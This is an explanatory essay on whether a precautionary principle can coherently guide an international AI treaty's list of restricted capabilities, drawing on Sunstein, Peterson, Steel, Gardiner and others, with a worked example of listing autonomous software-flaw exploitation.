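# Risk-Risk Tradeoffs and the Paralysis Objection to Precautionary Listing of AI Capabilities

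## What an AI treaty list would do, and how a restriction can create risk

Many international treaties restrict the items on a list, such as chemicals or weapons. The list, called a schedule, is usually in an annex, where governments can revise it without rewriting the treaty. A treaty on artificial intelligence could work the same way. Its schedule would name restricted capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do. The governments that joined the treaty (its parties) would add to the schedule as the technology changed.

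Developers cannot reliably predict what a new AI system will be able to do, so parties that wait for proof of harm may list a capability only after the harm has happened. Parties that list earlier are acting on precaution, because nobody has yet established the capability's dangers. But a restriction can also do damage. It can take a tool away from the people who defend computer networks or push development into countries outside the treaty, and it deprives everyone of whatever good the capability would have done. Some critics conclude that a strict rule of precaution is incoherent, because it forbids both the capability and the restriction. The strength of this paralysis objection against an AI treaty depends on which rule of precaution the parties adopt and how much damage restrictions do.

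### How a treaty list grows

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and travel far from where they are released. The convention's *Overview and Mandate* sets out how a chemical gets onto its lists. Any party may propose one. The secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information and sends it to an expert review committee, which applies screening criteria. If the chemical passes, the committee gathers evidence from governments and observers and writes a risk profile to determine whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm, far from its source, to warrant global action. Only after that does the committee address social and economic considerations, in a second document on managing the risk, and make a recommendation. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the member governments, makes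 the decision. It must take account of scientific uncertainty and decide "in a precautionary manner".

So the committee already considers the harm a restriction might do, though it does this after finding that a chemical is dangerous. It also wants substantial evidence before anything reaches the conference. In 2025 its members could not agree on a group of dioxins and furans containing bromine. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that they deferred the draft risk profile to collect more information on the link between the chemicals' long-range transport and harm to human health.

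Listing is slow. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), that spring's conference agreed to list the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with many time-limited exemptions, and two groups of industrial chemicals. The file on one of those groups, the medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, drew on papers from three successive committee meetings. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), the official notice of the three listings, is dated 16 December 2025, and a party that cannot accept a listing has one year from the notice to opt out. After that, the listing binds every party that has stayed silent, except those that had reserved the right to accept each listing separately. The decisions of May 2025 therefore start to bind parties by default only in mid-December 2026, about nineteen months later. That delay is tolerable for a pesticide that farmers have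 sprayed for decades, but for an AI capability it could cover several generations of models.

A thorough file also does not guarantee a listing. IISD's *BRS COPs protect health and environment by making visible the invisible* recounts that, days after the chlorpyrifos decision, governments could not agree even to share information about the same pesticide when it crosses borders. They were meeting under the Rotterdam Convention, which deals with trade in hazardous chemicals.

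### What the AI proposals would restrict

No AI treaty had a schedule of this kind as of December 2026. Recent diplomacy has mostly produced agreements to continue discussions. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that the American and Chinese presidents ended their September summit with plans to continue a dialogue on AI and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. A day later, Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards but thought it was too late to call for a halt, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. In the same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

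Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on longer and show how hard the last step is. In November 2026 governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Those talks run by consensus. Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was enough to keep it out of the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

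A framework convention could start without a list of restricted capabilities. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes such conventions as a two-step process, in which governments first accept loosely specified duties and later add detail through protocols. The list would fit most naturally into the second step.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has gone further and drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft has two main restrictions. The first limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Parties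 would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would stay unrestricted. Some existing models are above the limit for the ban, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about three times that many operations to train.

The second restriction works much more like a schedule. It covers research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across sites that inspectors do not monitor, and better AI chips and how to make them. A technical body would classify this research as either "controlled", meaning it may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". The body could also change the boundaries. If inaction would pose a security risk, its director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after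 thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This is far faster than the Stockholm procedure, and it leaves most parties without a vote.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to restrict capabilities directly, but they settled on computation because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. This is a problem for any list of capabilities, because an inspector can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts but can identify a capability only by testing the finished model. They acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead in the field, impose costs on industry and financial markets, open some paths to authoritarian abuse, and risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They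 accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

Other proposals include an appeal by at least 200 scientists and politicians, described by Jackson (2025) in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, for international "red lines" around certain uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons or mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want governments, AI firms and security experts to shape the technology together before present choices become constraints. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that, given technology executives' warnings, international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is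 possible to set limits on developing and deploying frontier AI that outsiders can verify and audit.

### Weak and strong precaution

All of this would mean acting before the evidence is complete, but precautionary rules differ greatly in what they demand. The weak precautionary principle holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Principle 15 applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and to measures that are "cost-effective". A government that follows it may still decline to act for reasons other than uncertainty, such as expense. *Precautions & nature*, an essay by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes weak versions of the principle as rules to which no reasonable person could object.

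The strong precautionary principle, which Sunstein calls paralysing, requires governments to restrict an activity whenever it poses a plausible risk of serious harm, unless someone shows it to be safe. The usual example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) compares it with the Rio text. Unlike Rio, Wingspread does not require the threatened harm to be serious or irreversible, has no clause about cost, and puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". But it calls only for "precautionary measures", which might fall well short of a ban. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 was stricter. Under it, where people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects, "the activities should not proceed."

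Two categories are rather coarse for the purpose. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, separated four versions, which run from permission to act through to a duty to ban:

- Non-preclusion: uncertainty about a significant risk does not by itself prevent regulators from acting on it.
- Margin of safety: regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm.
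- Best available technology: people who carry on a possibly harmful activity must use the best available means of reducing the risk, unless they show that it poses no appreciable risk.
- Prohibition: regulators ban a possibly harmful activity unless its proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

The last two are the strong ones because both put the burden of proving safety on the proponent. Stewart rejected them as conceptually unsound, but he thought regulators should account for people's aversion to very large harms and for the value of learning more before allowing a risky activity.

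Real procedures match these versions only roughly. Under the Stockholm Convention, a party that wants a listing must bring evidence and satisfy a committee, but uncertainty does not then prevent the listing, which is close to non-preclusion. The draft by Scher and colleagues combines versions. It includes a margin of safety, because it sets the upper limit on training below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. Two other provisions are closer to the prohibitory version. Above the lower threshold, developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty would presume that anyone who broke the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

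### Risks on both sides of a restriction

The standard terms for the harm that restrictions cause come from American debates about health and the environment. In *Risk versus Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) define the target risk as the one a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk as one that the measure creates or increases. A risk-risk tradeoff is a choice in which lowering the target risk raises a countervailing risk. Wiener has compared countervailing risks to illness caused by medical treatment. Doctors more or less accept such illness as a fact of life and work to manage it, and the comparison suggests that regulators should treat the side effects of their own measures the same way.

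*Risk versus risk*, Tumney's review of the book, describes one of its case studies, which concerns the schizophrenia drug clozapine. Clozapine can relieve the illness when other drugs fail, but it can also dangerously lower a patient's white blood cell count. The patient exchanges one risk for another of a different kind. In other cases the new risk is of the same kind, or affects someone else, and Graham and Wiener's four types combine these two distinctions. The AI examples below assume a treaty that restricts AI hacking tools to reduce break-ins.

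| Type | Kind of harm | Who bears it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same as the target risk | Same people | Hospitals lose the AI tools that found flaws in their networks, and suffer more break-ins. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same people | Hospitals fall back on cruder scanning tools, which crash the systems they test. |
| Risk transfer | Same as the target risk | Other people | Developers move to a country outside the treaty, and attackers use their tools on its neighbours. |
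| Risk transformation | Different | Other people | A firm abandons a general coding model to stay clear of the list, and patients elsewhere wait longer for medical software. |

The types matter because each requires a different calculation. An offset is the simplest because the harm and the victims are the same on both sides, so one figure can be subtracted from the other. A restriction whose offset exceeds its benefit increases the harm it was meant to reduce. Substitution requires a common scale for break-ins and crashes. Transfer often follows from displacement, the movement of restricted work to other countries, actors, methods or secret projects. It raises a question of fairness as well as size, since people in countries outside the treaty have no vote at the conference. Transformation requires a common scale and also raises the question of fairness.

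The four names do not indicate how large a countervailing risk is. Such risks are easy to think of for any restriction, so a list of them is a weak argument without evidence that they are likely and serious.

### A listing decision to work with

Suppose a party to an AI treaty proposes adding "autonomous discovery and exploitation of software flaws" to the treaty's schedule. An AI system with this capability searches programs for errors, then writes and runs code that uses them to break in, without a person directing each step. The target risk is a wave of attacks on computer systems by criminals or hostile states. The expert committee has found the danger plausible but has not been able to prove it.

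The conference has three options. It can decline to list the capability, which leaves each government to its own rules. It can adopt a full listing, under which parties prohibit everyone in their territory, including companies that want to search their own software for flaws, from developing or using such systems. Or it can list the capability but allow licences for defensive use, so that approved organisations may keep finding flaws to repair them.

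The choice is awkward because attackers and defenders do much the same work until the last step. Someone who has found a flaw can patch it or break in through it, and even a defender may need to try the break-in to learn whether the flaw is serious. A full listing could therefore cause an offset, with more break-ins for the people it was supposed to protect. Licences would reduce that harm, but only for organisations that obtain one, and somebody could steal or misuse any licensed copy. The difficulty that Scher and colleagues met also applies here. The parties could not know before training whether a model would have the listed capability, so they would have to test finished models or use a proxy such as computation.

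The weak principle allows the conference to choose either form of listing without waiting for proof, but does not help it decide between them. The strong principle calls for a full listing of the AI system. But taking defensive tools away from hospitals and power companies is also an activity that poses a plausible risk of serious harm, and no party can show that it is safe either.

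## The objection that strong precaution forbids every option

Economists usually complain that strict precaution costs too much. In 2003 Sunstein made a different complaint. Governments that apply the strong principle consistently get no advice from it at all, he argued, because restrictions carry risks as well. For the treaty conference and its proposal on software flaws, the argument runs as follows:

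1. The strong principle forbids any act that carries a plausible risk of serious harm, unless someone shows that the act is safe.
2. Leaving the capability off the schedule carries such a risk. Criminals or hostile states may use it in a wave of attacks, and nobody can show that they will not.
3. Listing the capability also carries such a risk. Hospitals and power companies may suffer break-ins through flaws that the banned tools would have found, and nobody can show that they will not.
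4. So the principle forbids both listing and not listing.
5. The conference must do one or the other.

The conference therefore breaks the principle whatever it does. Licensing defensive use still carries some of both risks, and postponing the decision leaves the capability unlisted in the meantime.

Sunstein's argument requires only a plausible possibility that a restriction would cause harm. He does not claim that the two risks are equal, or that a restriction would do more harm than good. For example, he says that cheaper and healthier genetically modified crops might save many lives, so blocking them might cause deaths, and that this possibility is enough to trigger the strong principle. A fear must be scientifically plausible, so one eccentric's warning does not count. This low standard applies to both sides, so anyone who wants the conference to act on a danger that its experts find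 plausible but cannot prove must let critics use equally weak evidence about the dangers of acting.

Whether anybody holds so strict a principle is disputed. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* calls the version Sunstein attacks hypothetical, but he does have examples. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate hearing on cloning that governments should prevent activities with uncertain but significant risks until science shows that the damage will not occur. A conference on Europe's seas declared that, where the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. These are campaigners' statements, and the working rules of treaties are often milder. The Stockholm Convention's procedure, for example, is close to the weak principle, so the paralysis objection barely applies to it.

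### Lost benefits and substitute risks

Restrictions cause harm in two ways, and Sunstein has a standard case of each. The first is the drug lag. A government that requires long testing before a medicine goes on sale protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them now, some of whom die. Precaution could therefore be a reason either to require the tests or to waive them.

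The other case is nuclear power, which people fear because of the small chance of a catastrophe. But a country that gives up reactors may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. China turned to nuclear power partly to reduce both kinds of harm. Sunstein grants that a country might avoid both reactors and coal by building solar plants, though in 2003 he thought the alternatives had problems of cost and feasibility. Solar power has become much cheaper since, which weakens the example, because the harm a ban does depends on what people can use instead.

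In the drug case, the restriction creates no new hazard but leaves an existing disease untreated. Sunstein calls what patients lose the "opportunity benefits" of the drug. In the nuclear case, the ban makes another hazard worse, and he calls the extra pollution and warming a substitute risk. The difference matters because a defender of strong precaution could say that the principle covers only harms that people cause, and that failing to cure someone is not causing harm. That reply would answer the drug case but not the nuclear case, so the paralysis objection still holds as long as one substitute risk is plausible. Under a listing of AI hacking tools, flaws that stay unrepaired are a lost benefit. Crashes from the cruder scanning tools that hospitals use instead are a substitute risk, and so are attacks from a country to which developers have moved.

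Sunstein also argues that expense alone can trigger the principle. Some researchers believe that costly regulation shortens lives by making people poorer, and he cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million or $15 million spent. A proposal to cut the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. On the $7.25 million estimate, spending $200 million could itself cause almost thirty deaths. If so, the strong principle counts against nearly every expensive rule, including rules with no other side effects. Sunstein does not endorse the figures, and researchers dispute both the effect and how it would work. The case against a full listing of hacking tools does not depend on these figures.

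### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

Many governments and campaigners find the strong principle useful, which is surprising if it forbids every option. Sunstein argues that it seems useful because they look at only some of the risks, and that well-known habits of mind determine which ones.

Loss aversion is the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes an equal gain. In experiments, people who had just received a mug, a chocolate bar or a pair of binoculars valued it far more highly than people who had not. A new technology's harms look like losses from the status quo, while its potential benefits look like gains that nobody has had yet, so regulators notice the harms and overlook the forgone benefits. For an AI schedule, this bias would be worst where the parties act earliest, because no hospital will campaign for an AI tool it has never used, whereas a hospital that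 has relied on one for two years will protest when a treaty takes it away.

People also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women and asked which sex had more names. Listeners tended to pick the sex whose names were more famous. Similarly, air crashes get far more public attention than heat waves, although one heat wave in Chicago in 1995 killed more than five hundred people. People would remember one dramatic attack by an AI system more easily than thousands of flaws that defenders had found and quietly repaired.

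Probability neglect means thinking about how bad an outcome would be and forgetting how unlikely it is. Someone who does this may demand a ban to prevent a remote danger even when the ban creates other dangers that are at least as likely. System neglect, another of Sunstein's mechanisms, is a failure to consider a rule's effects beyond the problem it addresses. He thinks it explains many disagreements between experts and the public, because experts are more likely to count an activity's benefits as well as its harms. He also blames a belief that nature is kind, which makes pesticides seem worse than the poisons plants produce. That belief probably has little effect on attitudes to software.

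None of this proves that the strong principle is wrong. The experiments show that people in general have these habits, and Sunstein infers from cases such as modified food that the same habits influence people who invoke precaution. Other habits have the opposite effect. He concedes that officials neglect distant dangers, and that people are too optimistic and shut out facts that make them anxious. A slogan about precaution might correct for that. He answers that health and environmental concerns are often on both sides of a dispute, as with nuclear power, and that officials can just as easily forget the people a new technology would have helped.

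The same goes for the defence that precaution protects the poor. It sometimes does, as with limits on greenhouse gases, but it can also hurt them. Sunstein cites Europe's strict limits on aflatoxin, a cancer-causing poison produced by mould. By one projection, the limits would prevent one death a year in the European Union, where liver cancer kills about 33,000. World Bank economists expected them to cut Africa's exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to Europe by 64 per cent.

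Sunstein accepts the weak principle. He calls it a truism but thinks some people need to hear it, and he cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain. Early doubts about the evidence on tobacco similarly slowed the public health campaign against smoking. He wants governments to match their response to the strength of the evidence, with more research when it is weak, public warnings when it is better and controls when it is stronger still. He later also defended narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

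### Steel's dilemma

Critics of the precautionary principle say that its weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before acting, and that its strong version is incoherent because it forbids every option. If they are right about both, the principle may have nothing useful to offer. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He defends the principle but thinks that its other defenders have not answered the objection.

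Calling the weak principle "trivial" is perhaps unfair, because it can serve as a rule of procedure. In a treaty, it stops a party from blocking a listing merely because the science is unsettled, a tactic industries have often used. But it leaves open whether the conference should approve the listing. Most defenders have therefore tried to rescue the strong version, and Steel rejects three of their attempts.

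Some would add a minimum standard of evidence, so that the principle applies only to dangers that meet it. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of the precaution also meet the standard. Suppose the conference ignored every danger without a documented precedent. Criminals have broken into many hospitals through unrepaired flaws, so the danger of taking away defensive tools would easily meet this standard, perhaps more easily than the danger of a new kind of attack. But if only one of the two dangers met the standard, the principle would give a clear answer. A minimum standard therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the decisions in which the principle forbids every option, and the size of the reduction depends on the evidence about each restriction.

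Per Sandin also tries to answer the objection, arguing that a precaution is always against some particular danger. When surgeons give a patient antibiotics before an operation, they are guarding against infection. Sandin treats the spread of resistant bacteria as a separate matter, so he sees no contradiction. Steel finds no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious harm when deciding what surgeons should do. Sandin's reply also amounts to conceding Sunstein's point that the principle seems to work only when people look at one danger at a time. The contradiction arises within a single decision, such as choosing the best general policy on antibiotics, so it would not help a defender to reply that any rule may give one answer for a single patient and another for a whole hospital. The drafters of an AI treaty would make Sandin's mistake if they told its experts to study only attacks.

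The remaining attempt appeals to the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so perhaps the harm an activity does should count for more than the good lost by restricting it. Steel replies that a government that issues a regulation is acting, so the damage from the regulation is harm that the government does. If it declines to regulate, it merely allows harm that others do. At the treaty conference, listing would take tools away from hospitals, while not listing would only allow crimes that others commit. The distinction would then favour not listing, the opposite of what its supporters want. It works better for a government's own hacking programme, because the duty not to do harm supports a state's decision to stop building such weapons.

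Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the size of the danger, but he says its advocates have left it too vague to answer the objection.

### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson has also called the precautionary principle incoherent, but he means something else by it. Peterson published a theorem in 2006 and explained it in plainer terms a year later, in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007). It concerns a much milder rule than Sunstein's, one that Peterson thinks every supporter of precaution must accept. It also uses the word "fatal" for any outcome beyond whatever line of badness the decision-maker draws, even if the line is blurred. The theorem has four conditions:

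- Precaution: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the act that is less likely to do so.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some case, prefer it.
- Archimedes: if a change makes a worse ordinary outcome more likely and a better one less likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
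- Total order: the decision-maker can rank any two acts, and the rankings fit together, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

A refined version of the precaution condition applies only when the chances of the fatal outcome are not negligible and differ by enough to matter.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. The conflict is mainly between the precaution and Archimedes conditions. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) illustrates this conflict with an example. The theorem needs only judgements that one outcome is more likely or better than another, but numbers make the conflict easier to see.

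| Outcome | Value | Chance under A | Chance under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | +10 | 25% | 15% |
| Good | +5 | 25% | 35% |
| Poor | −5 | 25% | 35% |
| Fatal | −10 | 25% | 15% |

Both acts have an expected value of zero, because B's smaller chance of the excellent outcome is exactly offset by its smaller chance of the fatal one. Someone who accepts this trade is indifferent between A and B. But the precaution condition requires the same person to prefer B, because B makes a fatal outcome ten percentage points less likely. Nobody can both prefer B and be indifferent between the two. The Archimedes condition requires only that some such pair of acts balances, but one pair is enough for the contradiction.

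Peterson concluded that precaution should go, since he considers the other three conditions fundamental to rational choice.

Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every option, while Peterson objects that following the rule in the theorem means breaking other rules of good decision-making. That rule never forbids every option. It compares two acts and picks the one with the smaller chance of a fatal outcome, so a conference that could estimate those chances would get a clear answer about software flaws. The two objections therefore need different answers. Evidence that a restriction causes little harm would weaken Sunstein's objection to that restriction but would not affect the theorem. Limiting precaution to catastrophes might satisfy Sunstein, but it would not answer Peterson because the theorem is already about catastrophes.

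Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to belief but not as a rule for action, which he thinks would prohibit most clinical trials, including useful ones. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after doctors gave them a new drug, TGN1412, at almost the same time. Precaution as a guide to belief would have led the researchers to expect a dangerous reaction, and they would not have dosed all six together. He thinks risk assessors should prefer false alarms to missed dangers and, according to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, should consider all expert views. But he does not accept that every new product is dangerous until someone proves it safe, because whoever makes a claim should have to support it.

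On this reading, a treaty's expert committee could assume both that an untested model can break into computers, until tests show otherwise, and that a ban would hurt hospitals. These assumptions can both be true, so the committee does not contradict itself, but the conference still needs another rule to decide what to do.

### Answers to the theorem

Boyer-Kassem accepts that Peterson's proof is valid but disputes its assumptions. He points out that the theorem assumes a known set of possible outcomes, whereas some supporters of precaution think that it matters most when nobody has such a list. His examples of harms that took people by surprise include ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons and the human disease that came from cattle with BSE. New AI capabilities could well cause unexpected harms too. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, answers that the decision-maker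 need not know the outcomes, as long as someone with more information could rank them. Boyer-Kassem largely accepts this, except for outcomes that nobody could compare however much they knew.

He also thinks that Peterson misstates precaution, because the formal version considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first method would kill the team in any of eight situations, each with a 4 per cent chance. The second would kill them in just one, with a 10 per cent chance. Peterson's rule compares 4 with 10 and recommends the first method, even though its total chance of killing them is 32 per cent.

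H. Orri Stefánsson (2018) reasonably replies in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that the eight situations should count as one if they all end in the same way. If they really do differ, Peterson's rule is not suited to them, and people should apply it only when each option has a single possible catastrophe. But a general principle of precaution must cover those simple cases, and if its guidance there is bad, the principle is wrong.

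Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedes condition, which denies that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. People who believe in precaution think such outcomes exist. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), his reply to Peterson's rejoinder, he argues that these people contradict only a rule they never accepted. On his reading, the theorem shows where precaution differs from cost-benefit analysis. Peterson had admitted in his rejoinder that the intuition behind the Archimedes condition conflicts with precaution.

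Steel had objected that nobody can find an exact balance between catastrophe and benefit without measuring both, and that decisions about precaution usually lack such measurements. Stefánsson showed that the problem remains without an exact balance. It arises if a larger benefit can sometimes at least make up for a somewhat larger chance of catastrophe, so supporters of precaution must reject that claim to avoid the problem. His example is AI. Most people who know of the warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe still support AI research, because they expect safer roads and better medical diagnoses.

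Supporters who allow such trades usually soften the principle, and Stefánsson found a problem with each of two ways of doing so. The first is to ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the treaty conference starts from a full listing and considers twenty small relaxations. Each raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by too little to count, and each lets defenders repair enough flaws to make the change worthwhile. By accepting each one, the conference ends with no listing, which it must then consider at least as good as the full listing. But the twenty increases add up to a large one, so under the precautionary principle the full listing is better, which contradicts that ranking.

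The second way is to ignore any chance of catastrophe below some fixed level. This keeps the rankings consistent, but the conference can no longer judge policies one at a time. A hundred unlisted capabilities might each carry a chance of catastrophe below the level, even though their combined chance is far above it. To apply the rule properly, officials would have to assess every policy they will ever consider together, which Stefánsson says is not feasible. This is a serious difficulty for a schedule, since its parties add items one by one.

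Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) drops almost all of Peterson's remaining assumptions, including the dominance and total order conditions. Decision-makers need not be able to compare every pair of outcomes or say which of any two events is likelier, only which options are acceptable. The paper keeps a very weak version of Archimedes: for at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic, the option with the clearly higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. The precaution condition rules out every such option, so the contradiction follows in one step.

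Stewart also generalised a simpler theorem of Peterson's, about a rule based only on the total chance of any catastrophe. Suppose two policies each carry a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic power cut, and the most likely cut lasts a week under the first policy and three months under the second. Applying the rule means accepting both policies, but anyone who thinks a worse catastrophe should be less likely will accept only the first.

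The generalisation answers Boyer-Kassem's point that some outcomes cannot be compared, because the contradiction no longer depends on comparing them. It also confirms his suspicion that the precaution and Archimedes conditions conflict even without the others. Calling the principle incoherent is therefore too strong. A person can follow it consistently by refusing every benefit, however large, that comes with a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson considers that position too implausible to discuss, and Steel reports that defenders of precaution often reject it as a caricature. Those who reject it need a rule that allows some of these trades and still counts as precautionary.

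Stewart suggests one with two steps. Decision-makers first collect all the estimates of probability that they cannot rule out, and discard any option that is not the best on at least one of them. Among the options that remain, they choose the one whose lowest expected result is highest. With invented figures for the software case, the estimates might look like this:

| Option | Expected result if AI mostly helps attackers | Expected result if AI mostly helps defenders |
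|---|---|---|
| No listing | −100 | +40 |
| Licences for defenders | −30 | +20 |
| Full listing | −35 | −20 |

The conference eliminates a full listing because it is not the best option in either column. It then chooses licences because their worst outcome is −30, compared with −100 for the remaining option. With different figures, any of the three options could come out best.

The order of the steps matters. The philosopher Paul Bartha and several co-authors, including Steel, would avoid catastrophe first and weigh ordinary costs and benefits afterwards. If a full listing gave the lowest chance of a catastrophic attack, their order could lead to choosing it, even though Stewart's had already ruled it out.

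## The reply that limits precaution to catastrophic harm

Some defenders of precaution would answer the paralysis objection by applying the strong principle only to catastrophes. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for lesser harms.

Suppose the treaty conference learns that unlisted hacking systems could shut down power, water and hospitals across several countries for months. The worst that anyone expects from a full listing is a few hundred extra break-ins a year. Both harms are serious, so the original principle forbids both options. Only the shutdown is a catastrophe, so a principle limited to catastrophes forbids leaving the capability unlisted but allows listing it.

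The answer then depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, a philosopher who defends precaution of this kind, means "outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely". Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, quotes her definition but thinks others are possible and that the choice between them is ethical. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, counts only threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. The long shutdown would meet Hartzell-Nichols's definition but probably not his. The conference would have to agree on a definition before it looked at any proposal. Otherwise a party could get the answer it wanted by setting the threshold low enough to include the harm it feared but high enough to exclude the harm its restriction would do.

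### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner published the best-known version of this reply in 2006. He based it on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, a person who chooses A will either receive $100 or be shot, and one who chooses B will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The maximin choice is B, but A might well be better for someone who knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

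Gardiner therefore limits the rule to special cases. He follows John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice but did not think it a good rule in general. As Steel sets them out, Gardiner's conditions are:

- Nobody knows how probable the possible outcomes are.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe.

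Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. He thought climate change met his tests because the climate is too complex for reliable probability estimates, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions.

When all the conditions hold, only the precaution rules out catastrophe. The principle forbids every other option but permits the precaution, so it does not cause paralysis. The proposal to list the discovery and exploitation of software flaws fits these conditions much less well.

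The condition about probabilities is perhaps the easiest to meet. Criminals have been breaking into networks for decades, and police and insurers keep records of the damage, so experts have some evidence. But those records are of little use for estimating the probability of attacks by AI systems that work without direction. Gardiner's wording covers decision-makers who have reason to "sharply discount" what they know about probabilities, and officials could reasonably do that here.

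A full listing would not be certain to prevent a catastrophic attack. A government outside the treaty could build the systems, a party could build them in secret, and a criminal could keep a copy made before the listing. A full listing would also place a significant burden on defenders. Licensing defenders to use the systems would reduce that burden, but the systems could then be stolen from them, which would make the listing less certain to work. So the conference can meet the condition about cost only by falling further short of the condition about certainty.

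As for the alternatives, the experts have found a wave of attacks plausible, but they might not find it plausible that the wave could make millions of people suffer severely. A full listing might also lead to the same catastrophe if attackers kept their systems while defenders gave theirs up.

### Sunstein's three grounds

Sunstein (2006) endorsed a version of this reply three years after he made the paralysis objection. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, he argues that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. He applies the idea to climate change, bird flu, terrorism and several other dangers, and gives three grounds for it.

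People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as ten thousand certain deaths, but officials may treat that chance as zero. Politicians also have a motive to delay, because they must pay for precautions now and the benefits may not arrive until the distant future. The reply also rests on the difference between risk, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot.

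Only uncertainty calls for a special rule of choice. An official who underestimates expected values needs to multiply each outcome's probability by its value, and the result might favour either option. The point about delay is probably the most useful one for a treaty, because governments whose companies sell an AI capability would bear the loss from a listing immediately, while the attacks it prevented would be invisible and perhaps years away.

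### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep the most demanding parts of strong precaution. They hold that nobody should take an action or adopt a policy with a suspected risk of severe harm to public health or the global environment without near-certainty that it is safe, and that its proponents must supply the proof. They answer the charge of paralysis by confining this rule to domains they identify with the mathematics of ruin, which concerns problems where a system may fail completely.

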